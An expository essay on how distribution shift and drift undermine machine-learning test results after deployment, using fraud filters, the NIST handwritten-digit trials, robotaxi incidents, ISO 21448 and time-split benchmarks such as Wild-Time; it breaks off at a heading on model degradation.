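# How deployment environments change in ways developers cannot anticipate, and what this does to machine-learning reliability

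## What a test before release assumes about the future

In machine learning, developers build software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing rules by hand. A bank that wants to stop payment fraud collects past payments, each with a label (the correct answer, here "fraud" or "honest"), and adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Agreement on those same payments is poor evidence of quality, because the developers chose the model to fit them. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that error on the training examples is generally a biased estimate of error on the wider population, while estimating error from fresh examples only requires taking an average. Developers therefore set some of the data aside before training and score the finished model on it, which is called a held-out test. Hardt (2025),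 in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

After release, the model works on later cases in a deployment environment, which is everything the system meets or depends on, including its inputs, users, other software, institutions and physical surroundings. That environment keeps changing. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives several examples, including an advertising model whose developers forgot to account for the launch of the iPad and a shop's recommendation system that keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas. Researchers speak of distribution shift or dataset shift when the cases in use differ from the cases in training, and of drift when the difference develops over time.

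### From a test score to a forecast

Let Pₜ stand for the distribution at time t, meaning the probabilities with which inputs and their correct answers occur then. P₀ belongs to the period in which the developers gathered their data and P₁ to some later period of use. If Pₜ stays the same over time, it is stationary. Now suppose the fraud filter errs on 5% of 10,000 held-out payments, and the bank concludes that it will err on about 5% of next year's payments. That conclusion rests on four premises:

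1. The test cases come from P₀.
2. There are enough of them, each independent of the others, that luck in the draw hardly matters.
3. Later cases also come from P₀, so that P₁ = P₀.
4. The system's surroundings stay as they were.

Developers can check where their test cases came from, and they can usually pay for more of them. The other two premises are about the future, so developers cannot check them yet.

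A test before release can mislead even if nothing changes afterward, because the test cases may come from the wrong population. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students instead. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, and a held-out test from the same samples would have confirmed this, because the groups also differed in age, hormones, diet and much else. The score would not have shown whether the classifier could detect the disease among older men.

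The assumption that a system's surroundings will stay the same is broader than the assumption that later cases will resemble the tested ones. A fraud filter may process the same payments as before and still protect the bank less well because the bank has halved the staff who investigate its alarms. The system can also change its own surroundings. In another case from Dive into Deep Learning, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts to lend on that basis. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, but none has become more creditworthy. The lender's test was sound for conditions in which shoes did not affect lending decisions, and using the model changed those conditions.

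How developers choose the held-out data also matters. Cases are independent when knowing one does not change the odds for the next. They are exchangeable, which is a weaker property, when every order of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, and Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, give this as the justification for splitting data at random. Shuffling the data before splitting it makes the training and test parts exchangeable, even if the data covers five years in which fraud changed completely. Each payment has the same chance of landing in either part, so the two can differ only by luck. But next year's payments were not in the shuffled data, so the shuffle does not make them exchangeable with the training data. The shuffle also hides any trend within the five years, which a time split (all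 test cases later than all training cases) would leave visible.

### What a large sample buys

Write e₀ for the model's true error rate under P₀, and ê for its error rate on n test cases. For independent cases, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 gives

Pr(|ê − e₀| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a margin that holds with 95% confidence, ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000 this is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, so a filter that errs on 5% of 10,000 held-out payments has a true error rate between 3.6% and 6.4% under P₀. The margin is wide because the inequality requires no knowledge of P₀ or of how the model works. The usual normal approximation, which uses the fact that the observed rate is near 5%, gives a margin of only about 0.4 points.

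Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, so small tests measure error rates imprecisely. In the early 1990s a team at AT&T Bell Laboratories scored its digit readers on 2,007 digits from handwritten ZIP codes (US postal codes). LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recall in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that the statistical uncertainty made them uncomfortable once error rates fell to about 3%, or 60 mistakes. For 2,007 cases, Hoeffding's margin is 3.0 percentage points, as large as the error rate itself, while the normal approximation gives about 0.7.

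The margin of error holds for a single model that the developers fixed before opening the test. If they score 1,000 models on the same 10,000 cases and keep the best, they need a margin of 2.3 points to cover all 1,000 at once. If they use each score to design the next model, even that margin may be too small.

The other condition is independence, which fails when cases come in clusters. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports a handwriting test that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on 58,646 digits from only 500 writers. Someone who puts a bar through one seven will do the same to the next. Hoeffding's margin is 0.6 points if every digit counts as independent, but 6.1 points if only the writers do and one averages their individual error rates.

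The formula does not include P₁, the new distribution. Ten million independent test cases would shrink the margin around e₀, the error rate under the old distribution, to 0.04 points, but would leave the error rate under the new one as uncertain as before.

### How far the error rate can move

To connect the two periods one needs some measure of how far apart P₀ and P₁ are. A convenient one is the total variation distance, TV(P₀, P₁): the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For any loss L between 0 and 1, the average loss in the two periods obeys

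|E₁[L] − E₀[L]| ≤ TV(P₀, P₁).

When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the average loss is the probability of an error. The total variation distance is by definition the largest difference in any event's probability between the test and deployment distributions, so the probability of an error can change by at most that distance. For graded losses between 0 and 1, the average loss equals the probability that the loss exceeds a threshold u, averaged over all u from 0 to 1. Each of those probabilities can change by at most the total variation distance, so the average loss can change by no more than that distance.

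Take the filter with its 5% error rate, and suppose that later 5% of payments are of a new kind on which it always errs, while the other 95% are as before. The new error rate is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 100% = 4.75% + 5% = 9.75%.

The error rate has nearly doubled, although the filter is as accurate as before on payments of the old kind. The total variation distance is 0.05, so the rate could be at most 10%. The actual rate is slightly lower because the filter was already getting some of the displaced payments wrong. With the sampling margin included, the bank could have stated before release, with 95% confidence, that the later error rate would be at most 5 + 1.4 + 5 = 11.4%, provided it knew that the distance would be no more than 0.05. It could not have known this, because its 10,000 test payments included none of the new kind, and even ten million from the same period would have included none.

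The bound is a worst case and often very loose, so a large distance doesn't prove harm. Suppose each payment record includes its date. No later record shares a date with an earlier one, so the distance between the two sets of complete records is 1 and the bound permits any error rate. If the filter ignores the date, we can leave that field out when measuring the distance, which may then drop to almost zero.

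### Three kinds of drift in one fraud filter

A single distance also combines changes that have different effects and need different repairs. The standard classification is based on what changes and what stays fixed. Let x be the input (the details of a payment) and y the correct answer.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes but the correct answer for each input does not. Suppose the filter misclassifies 2% of domestic payments and 20% of foreign ones, because it had few foreign examples to learn from. When 10% of payments are foreign, its error rate is 3.8%. The bank then takes over a travel company's customers, the foreign share rises to 30%, and the error rate rises to 7.4%. (The total variation distance is 0.2, so the bound allows a rise of up to 20 points, and the actual rise is 3.6.) If the developers have a sample of the new inputs, even without labels, they can retrain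 the filter, weighting each old example by the ratio of its input's new probability to its old one. Dive into Deep Learning notes that this fails for an input that had zero probability in the old data, because it would need an infinite weight. The new kind of payment in the worked example is such an input.

Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, P(y), while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. A fraud filter faces label shift when, for example, a gang buys a batch of stolen card numbers and uses them just as earlier thieves did. Suppose the filter catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments, and fraud rises from 0.2% to 1% of payments. For every 100,000 payments, the number of missed frauds rises from 20 to 100, while false alarms barely change, from 998 to 990. An alarm is also much stronger evidence of fraud than before, because the share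 of flagged payments that are frauds rises from 15% to 48%.

The bank can estimate the new fraud rate before any cardholder complains. If the filter now flags 1.89% of payments, the fraud rate π must satisfy 0.9π + 0.01(1 − π) = 0.0189, which gives π = 1%. This works only if the change is label shift. Honest customers who take up unusual shopping habits could raise the number of alarms by the same amount, and the bank would then infer a rise in fraud that had not happened.

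With concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes. A one-dollar payment to an online charity used to be a small gift, but once thieves begin using such payments to test stolen cards, most of them are fraud. The definition of the label can also change. For example, a regulator may decide that a transfer counts as fraud if a swindler talked the customer into making it. Unlabelled data may give no sign of either change. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which all cats become "dogs" and all dogs become "cats" while the pictures stay the same. Nobody who has only the pictures can detect the change, so no method can promise good results without some assumption about how the later distribution relates to the earlier one. The usual remedy is to collect new labels and train the model further.

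Real changes seldom fit only one category. Suppose the bank introduces instant transfers between phones. Small payments to private persons replace card purchases, so the inputs change. Fraud becomes more frequent because thieves prefer payments that can't be reversed. And a first payment of 900 dollars to a stranger, once a strong sign of fraud, is now usually for second-hand goods such as a sofa. The categories also overlap in theory. If fraud becomes five times as common but looks the same as before, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of fraud by about five for every payment, so pure label shift also changes the probability of each answer given the input. It seems best to treat the three names as a developer's assumptions about what has stayed fixed. A bank that has to choose a repair before the labels come in makes such an assumption, even if only implicitly.

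### The NIST digits

Handwriting recognition is an early and well-documented case of a test that did not match use. The US Census Bureau wanted machines to read handwritten census forms, and Wilkinson and colleagues report that its staff had been told for almost three decades that the technology would soon be ready. In 1992 the Bureau and NIST held an open trial. Twenty-nine groups from North America and Europe signed up, and twenty-six returned results. NIST sent them training characters written by 2,100 of the Bureau's field workers, but the characters in the official test came from 500 high-school students who filled in the forms during class.

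The groups followed normal practice and held back some of the training data to check their systems. LeCun and colleagues report that many groups had error rates below 1% on these checks but did much worse on the official test, which distressed them. Only about half of the systems had error rates under 5% on the students' digits. A person who classified 10,000 of the same digits got 1.6% wrong.

NIST then measured the mismatch by training one type of classifier on 450 writers from one group and testing it on other writers from that group and on writers from the other group.

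| Training data | Error on census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| 450 census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| 450 students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A classifier trained on census workers' digits had an error rate four times as high on students' digits as on those of other census workers. Chance cannot explain this, since the rates varied between blocks of fifty writers with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5 points. But a classifier trained on students' digits did about equally well on both groups. Wilkinson and colleagues infer that the students' digits were more general, varied enough to cover the census workers' styles as well.

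The reasons the two sets differed are less certain. Students more often put a bar through the seven. Kodak entered two versions of one system, and adding barred sevens to the training data alone cut the error rate from 4.7% to 4.1%. Motivation may also have played a part, because the field workers in the set were the 2,100 out of 3,400 who returned the form. Software may have contributed too. NIST used different programs to cut the characters out of the two sets of forms, and the program for the field workers' forms failed on a much larger share of them, so the hardest characters may never have reached the training set.

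The official test was probably better suited to the Bureau's purpose than the developers' own held-out checks, even if it seems unfair, because, as Wilkinson and colleagues remark, the students' attitude was likely closer to that of the general public filling in a census form. The held-out checks satisfied the first two premises and accurately measured performance on census workers' handwriting, but they were misleading about performance on the public's. The conference report's one recommendation to prospective buyers was to test a system thoroughly on data from their own application, in a realistic setting.

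In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges argue that sensible conclusions from learning experiments should not depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing. They therefore mixed digits written by census workers with digits written by students. MNIST, the "modified NIST" set, has 30,000 training digits from each group and a public test set of 5,000 from each, with no writer in both parts. This was reasonable for comparing algorithms, and it made the premise that test and use share one distribution true by construction. But an MNIST score is an error rate for a population of half census workers and half students, which no post office or bank serves. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, count over 30,000 citations of the set in two decades.

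MNIST had no record of who wrote each digit until Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the images back to their writers. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, used that record to assemble 10,000 valid ZIP codes, each in one person's handwriting. A neural network that misread 0.83% of MNIST digits got 2.99% of the ZIP codes wrong. An older type of classifier misread 2.07% of the digits and got 7.0% of the ZIP codes wrong. The change of use partly helped the older classifier, since independent errors on five digits at its MNIST rate would have made 9.9% of the ZIP codes wrong. Wagstaff thinks the likely reasons include label shift, because eights and nines are rarer in ZIP codes than in MNIST and classifiers make more errors on some digits than on others, though errors that cluster in the same bad handwriting would have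 a similar effect. The neural network was better nationally, but in the postal area that Wagstaff gives as Colorado and Wyoming, its error rate was five percentage points higher than the older classifier's.

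## What makes a change unforeseen

Developers can predict some changes precisely. The shop that kept recommending Santa hats after Christmas, for example, could have known the date years in advance. Developers may expect other changes but not know when they will happen, or not know how large they will be. Some changes are of a kind they never thought of. How much a test before release can help depends on which of these cases applies.

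### Four cases

Regular changes follow a calendar. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman mentions heavy parkas and shorts, ordinary clothes that may be missing from a driverless car's training data if developers collected it in the wrong season. If developers test only on data from May to August, the premise that later cases come from P₀ fails, but they could have avoided this by collecting data for a full year.

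Developers know that floods, hurricanes and earthquakes will happen, but not when. They can simulate a flooded street and measure how often a self-driving car fails there. They still can't calculate next year's overall failure rate, because they don't know what share of trips will run into a flood. Suppose the car fails on 0.01% of ordinary trips and 5% of flooded ones. If floods affect 0.1% of trips, the overall rate is 0.015%, and if they affect 1%, it is 0.06%, four times as high. This is a case of covariate shift in which only the proportions of ordinary and flooded trips are unknown.

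Developers can also foresee a kind of change but not its scale. Many robotaxis (driverless taxis) request help from remote staff when their software has low confidence in what to do. Suppose the staff can answer 2,000 requests an hour and usually get 1,000. If some event raises this to 3,000, the backlog grows by 1,000 an hour, and after two hours a new request waits an hour for an answer. Each car may still drive as well as it did in testing, but its developers tested it on the assumption that answers would be prompt. Something similar happened to Waymo in a San Francisco blackout. Its cars could handle dark traffic signals but sent a "concentrated spike" of requests for confirmation, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS.

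Finally, a change may be of a kind that nobody listed. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a line of robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco, reportedly because a concert elsewhere in the area had overloaded the cell phone network. No list of conditions on the street where the cars stopped would have included the concert. But the developers had presumably thought of lost connections in general, so whether this one was of a new kind depends partly on how narrowly the kinds are defined. This makes the kinds hard to count in practice.

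### Unforeseen by whom

A change that surprised the developers may have been obvious to someone else. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, classes the 1987 stock market crash as a "known unknown" (a hazard that people have identified but do not fully understand) for a prescient few and an "unknown unknown" for almost everyone else. Similarly, the concert's organizers knew its date, and network operators know what large crowds do to phone service, so the robotaxi company could have asked them. Changes that nobody could have foreseen are much harder to name, since someone usually turns out to have predicted them. Companies in trouble also have an incentive to call a change unforeseeable.

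Koopman and Widen discuss a crash in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked but struck the pedestrian too. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over with the pedestrian underneath. The company tried to present this as an unforeseeable freak event. Probably nobody had predicted that exact sequence, but developers could have covered it without predicting it, by writing a rule that a car must not move after hitting someone until it has located that person.

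People also cope with events for which they made no plan. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Pollack and colleagues (2020) give the example of motorists in Japan in 2011, shown on television, who met a tsunami wave, turned around and drove away. They argue that engineers can build systems to handle situations that no designer considered. Whether anyone foresaw a change therefore does not determine whether the system will fail when it comes.

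In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction between risk, where people can calculate the odds or read them off a record of similar cases, and uncertainty, where the case is too unlike others for such a record to exist. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly how many will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Seasons are risk in this sense, and so are floods in a city with long weather records. A surge larger than any on record is closer to uncertainty, because the developers have to extrapolate. A change that nobody listed has no class of similar cases to count. People can still name a probability for it, as they do when they bet, but no record supports the number.

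### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Carmakers have a standard for some of this, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448. It covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. The cause may be a gap in the specification, such as a road sign that nobody thought to include, or a limit on what the sensors and software can do. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks on the software.

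The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, by whether developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behavior. In *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis*, Khatun, Wagner and colleagues call the area of unknown hazardous scenarios the most critical. Developers shrink this area by finding the scenarios in it, for example by varying the details of a known hazard in a simulator. Once they know of a scenario, they can change the vehicle or restrict its use.

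In the standard, "known" means known to the developers at a given moment, so a scenario can count as unknown even if someone could have foreseen it. The classification also works less well for changes of scale, since one dark traffic signal can be known and harmless but thousands of them on the same evening are hazardous.

A long list of newly found scenarios is weak evidence of safety. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the size of each area in the standard represents the number of scenarios, not their risk, and developers must show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low. Koopman and Widen object that the standard assumes developers can do this before the first release. It provides for later improvement, but it expects developers to know enough at the start to have reduced the risk to a reasonable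 level.

### Two estimates of the unseen

Statistics does offer ways to estimate the probability of things that have not happened yet. The simplest is the rule of three. If a system has a probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

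After n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability. For 10,000 trials, the bound is 0.03%. Hoeffding's margin for the same number of trials is 1.4 percentage points, so using the fact that no failure occurred gives a much tighter bound.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, find the same formula in an annex to ISO 21448, where it sets the distance a car must drive without incident. If one incident per 100 million miles is acceptable, the distance at 95% confidence is 300 million miles. A car that has a single incident fails the test, and if the incident was serious enough, the developers must change the system and start again. They can decide in advance to tolerate one incident, but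 then the distance rises to 474 million miles. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, suggests testing for three to ten times the interval between mishaps, and notes that a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

While the rule of three concerns failures, the Good–Turing estimate concerns the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. That chance is about f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n cases. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the estimate to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, in the 1940s.

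To see why, imagine that a robotaxi company has logged 100,000 trips and sorted them by the most unusual thing that the car met. Forty kinds occur exactly once. Now shuffle the trips and look at the last one. Its kind is missing from the other 99,999 trips only if it is one of those forty, and the probability of that is 40/100,000, or 0.04%. If the next real trip is exchangeable with the logged ones, it should be new with almost the same probability. At 500,000 trips a week, about 200 trips a week will be of kinds that the log does not contain. (Luck in the draw could easily move this figure by 30 or more.)

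*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case need not be difficult, even if it never came up during development, so the cars may handle many of the 200 new trips. If they handle nine in ten new kinds of trip, the company should expect about 20 failures a week on such trips.

The estimate also depends on how the company defines a kind. If it distinguishes every combination of weather, street and clothing, almost every trip is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. If it counts all trips as one kind, the estimate is zero. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*. They sorted motion-sensor data from two people into 14 activities, then into 78 states by adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement. The share of the data in thinly covered states rose, although the data were the same. They also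 sorted 275 hospital admissions by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code, and 95% had a code that occurred fewer than five times.

Developers have no neutral way to choose the kinds. Ideally, the kinds would separate cases in which the vehicle should behave differently, but to choose them that way, developers must already know what matters. A company that never recorded phone network load would have logged every trip near a concert as ordinary.

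### The stationary world behind both estimates

The rule of three and the Good–Turing formula both describe further draws from the distribution that produced the data. The rule of three assumes the same probability p for every trial, past and future. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, defines the Good–Turing quantity as the chance of something new in another sample from the *current* source. Both formulas, like Hoeffding's, leave out P₁.

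Suppose that delivery robots appear on the city's streets next month, and that 1% of trips meet one. The share of new trips rises from 0.04% to about 1.04%, or from 200 a week to 5,200. If the 100,000 logged trips included no crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the crash rate, or 15 crashes a week. But if 1 in 100 encounters with a robot ends in a crash, these encounters alone will cause 50 crashes a week. The company's arithmetic was correct, and a longer log would not have helped, because it too would have been recorded before the robots appeared.

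The system itself may also change. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that each software update, like each change in the operating environment, potentially invalidates earlier driving experience. If a company updates its software every week and can't count trips made before the update, it has only one week's trips to bound the failure rate. By the rule of three, a week without failures is compatible with a rate of up to three failures a week, and ten years of such weeks would not lower that bound. Betschinske and colleagues discuss reusing recordings from older systems, which would help, but developers would first have to show that the old data are equivalent for the purpose.

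It is also doubtful that the cases are independent. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) lists events that affect many cars at once, including clock changes, blizzards, Halloween costumes and coordinated attacks. When such an event occurs, there is less evidence than the number of cases suggests, as with the 58,646 digits from only 500 writers. If a fleet makes half a million trips on one Halloween evening, they are closer to one trial of how it copes with Halloween than to half a million.

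### Koopman's heavy tail

Surprises can keep occurring even when the distribution of situations stays the same. A distribution has a heavy tail, as the term is used here, when a very large number of kinds of situation are each extremely rare but together make up a substantial share of cases. Koopman's 2018 talk compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and the developers test for a billion miles and fix everything they find.

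| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of kinds found | nearly all | about 1% |
| Miles per surprise after all fixes | very many | 1.01 million |

If there are few kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times, and with luck the developers can fix them all. The thousand surprises are nearly all different when there are many kinds, so fixing them removes 1,000 of 100,000 kinds and lengthens the interval between surprises by 1%. To halve the rate of surprises, the developers would have to drive about 69 billion miles.

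Developers can tell from their logs whether there are few or many kinds of surprise, because the Good–Turing estimate also works on the surprises alone. It uses the share of past surprises that are the only one of their kind to estimate the chance that the next will be of a new kind. If there are few kinds, this share is close to zero, so the next surprise will almost certainly be familiar. If there are many, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so the next has about a 99% chance of being new. A company would give better evidence by publishing this share than by publishing the number of problems it has fixed.

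It is still uncertain how heavy the tail is for real cars, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that one simple power law, a type of curve whose tail falls off slowly, fits risky driving behavior in data from several continents, with both human and automated drivers. This suggests a heavy tail, but the finding concerns how often risky behavior occurs, not how many different kinds of surprise exist. A reader of *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post with a similar argument, correctly objected that every real tail ends somewhere, but the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's second world are also finite and still far too many to find by driving.

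In the more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that fixes may not work, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He also points out that the world keeps changing, so new kinds of edge cases appear while developers are working through the old ones.

### Can a finite test cover the future?

These points are the materials for a general argument that testing before release can never be enough:

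1. A test contains a finite number of cases, and the developers choose or collect all of them before release.
2. After release, the system will meet kinds of case that the test did not contain.
3. Good results on tested kinds do not guarantee good results on other kinds.

So no finite test can guarantee how the system will perform after release. Simulation does not remove this limit, because simulators and closed test tracks, as Koopman says, cover only what the developers have thought of. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) similarly says that most evaluations before release take place in controlled environments that "cannot account for real-world dynamics".

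The argument seems to rule out a guarantee, but few engineers expect one. They want to know whether the remaining risk is small, and it might be even if every premise is true.

One response is to restrict a system's use so that it seldom encounters conditions it wasn't tested in. Engineers call the conditions they designed a system for its operating domain ("operational design domain" in the standards). A robotaxi, for instance, may be allowed to drive only in one city, below a certain speed and in dry weather. This is probably the most effective response because it removes whole classes of change at once. Developers don't need to train a car to handle snowplows, for example, if it never leaves Phoenix.

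But a domain excludes only the conditions that someone thought to name. The stranded robotaxis were in their permitted area, and nothing about the street had changed. Koopman and Widen add that the limits must be enforced. A pilot can decide not to take off in a storm, but a driverless car must detect that it has left its domain and respond safely, for example when a downpour arrives despite a sunny forecast. Detection is hard when the relevant feature was never in the training data. A car that has not learned what emergency tape means may treat yellow tape across a street as a harmless strip of plastic. Koopman and Widen report that robotaxis have dragged such tape down the road and driven through a construction zone into wet concrete.

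Another reply is that although all test cases come from the past, the past contained changes too. If later changes resemble earlier ones, developers can estimate the harm from later changes by measuring the harm from earlier ones, which turns part of Knight's uncertainty back into risk. For example, a bank with eleven years of payments can train its fraud filter on each year and test it on the next, which gives ten measurements of how a year's change affects the filter.

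Ten years provide only ten trials, however, even if each year holds millions of payments. If the filter never did badly in those trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a bad year is still 26%. (The approximation 3/n would give 30%, but it is rough for so few trials.) The calculation also assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, which is again an assumption of stationarity, but about changes instead of cases. This assumption is more plausible for weather than for fraud, because thieves look for methods that the filter has not encountered.

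One objection to the third premise is that much of what looks new is a variation on something familiar. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) suggests that developers argue for "coverage", meaning that safety-relevant cases are very likely either in the data or similar enough to cases in the data that the correct answer carries over. Broad training data make coverage more plausible. In one modest example, the NIST students' varied handwriting also prepared a classifier for the census workers' digits.

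Scenes that look similar can require different actions. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. The two scenes may look almost the same to a camera, and any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs. In the first scene, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they intend to, and then go. In the second, it should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Adding data helps if it includes enough such pairs, but developers can only estimate from past cases whether it does. More varied data does not protect against pure concept drift, in which the correct output changes for inputs the training data already covers.

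## Elapsed time and the ageing of an unchanged model

A released model will compute the same outputs from the same inputs ten years later, unless somebody changes its parameters. It ages only because the world comes to differ from its training data. This follows from the total variation bound, since if P₁ equals P₀, the distance between them is zero and the average error stays the same, however many years have passed.

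Small changes of several kinds add up over time, though. Vocabulary shifts. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "neural network attack", a phrase first used by computer security researchers that later became more common in machine learning. The most likely category for a paper with that phrase in its title therefore changed, which is concept drift. Fashions alter the inputs, so a classifier that learned from 1950s portraits to tell boys from girls by hair length may fail on portraits from the 1970s. When a hospital adopts a more sensitive blood test, the same patients produce more positive results, and a positive result becomes weaker evidence of serious illness. Facts also go out of date, as when the answer to the question of who governs a country changes every few years but the wording of the question doesn't.

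Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, gives an extreme case of ageing vocabulary. Kocur trained language models only on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and compared how well they predicted words from that period and later words in matching sentences. For the largest model, prediction loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words. Since a byte is roughly one letter, the model gives each letter of a newer word, on average, about a ninth of the probability it gives a letter of an older one. Two modern Polish models show no such gap. Few developers will release a model that is a century out of date, but the same problem affects any model, on a smaller scale, when its users adopt new words.

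### Wild-Time and Drift Happens

Wild-Time is a benchmark (a shared test for comparing methods) with five datasets and six tasks. Yao and colleagues used a time split, training models on the earlier years of each dataset and comparing their scores on held-out cases from those years with their scores on later years. The last column below gives the best score on the later years among 13 training methods.

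| Task | Score on training years | Later years, plain training | Later years, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student in a yearbook portrait (1930–2013) | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use in a satellite image (2002–2017) | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days (2008–2019) | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital (2008–2019) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Topic of a news headline (2012–2018) | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
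| Subject of a scientific preprint, from its title (2007–2022) | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

Most of the scores are percentages of correct answers. For predicting death in hospital, the score is the AUROC times 100. The AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so random guessing would score about 50.

Yao and colleagues put the average drop at 20%. For plain training, the average drop across the six rows is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores, so the 20% presumably includes the other methods. Some of those methods update a model on one period after another while limiting what it forgets, and others search for patterns that hold in every period. None of them eliminated the drop, and even choosing the best method for each task in hindsight would have recovered only 3.4 of the 11.5 points. One method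 did best on preprints and hospital readmissions but scored ten points lower than plain training did on satellite images.

These figures can't show how common ageing is, because Yao and colleagues only accepted datasets on which scores fell substantially. They also left out sudden changes. The decline was not always steady. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, perhaps because some later fashions were closer to the old ones.

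Four years later, in *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested whether some types of model age faster than others. They trained versions of each type on all data up to different cutoffs, then tested every version on every later period. On the yearbook portraits, convolutional networks (which build up an image from small local patterns) scored about 92.8% on the last period of their training data and lost up to 13.9 points on later ones. The smallest of the simple networks, which treat an image as an unordered list of pixels, started at 69.3% and lost 7.1 points. Similarly, among models that predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews, those that were most accurate at first had the largest increases in error.

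Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the features the models use, because details that separate the classes sharply in one decade are also the most specific to that decade. They used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that affect the output most. A convolutional network trained on data up to 1970 relied mainly on a small area around the eyes, while the simple network used the whole image. They conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust after release.

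The convolutional networks lost the most accuracy but were still about 17 points ahead of the simple network on later portraits, and their lead disappeared only for the most distant years. Whether they aged faster also depends on how the loss is measured. With two roughly equal classes, guessing is right about 50% of the time, so the simple network began 19.3 points above chance and lost 37% of that margin. The convolutional networks began 42.8 points above chance and lost 32%, so by this measure the more accurate models aged slightly more slowly.

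Holzinger and Colletti also tested pretrained encoders, networks that other developers had already trained on large general collections. They froze these and fitted only a small final layer to the portraits. The encoders lost 7.9 to 10.4 points, less than the convolutional networks did. But all nine encoders appeared after 2013, the year of the last portraits, so their general training may already have covered the later fashions, an advantage that an encoder released today would not have on portraits from the 2030s.

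The same doubt applies to the study's mildest result. When models sorted preprints into seven subjects, most lost only about 3 points, on a scale like the one for hospital deaths above. All of them used text representations from a pretrained encoder, in most cases RoBERTa, which dates from 2019, while the test covered papers from 2000 to 2025. The task was also easier than Wild-Time's, which requires choosing one of 172 categories from the title alone. To know how fast a model will age, a developer has to measure it on the actual task, because the subject matter and the type of model are not enough to predict it.

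### The claim that 91% of models degrade

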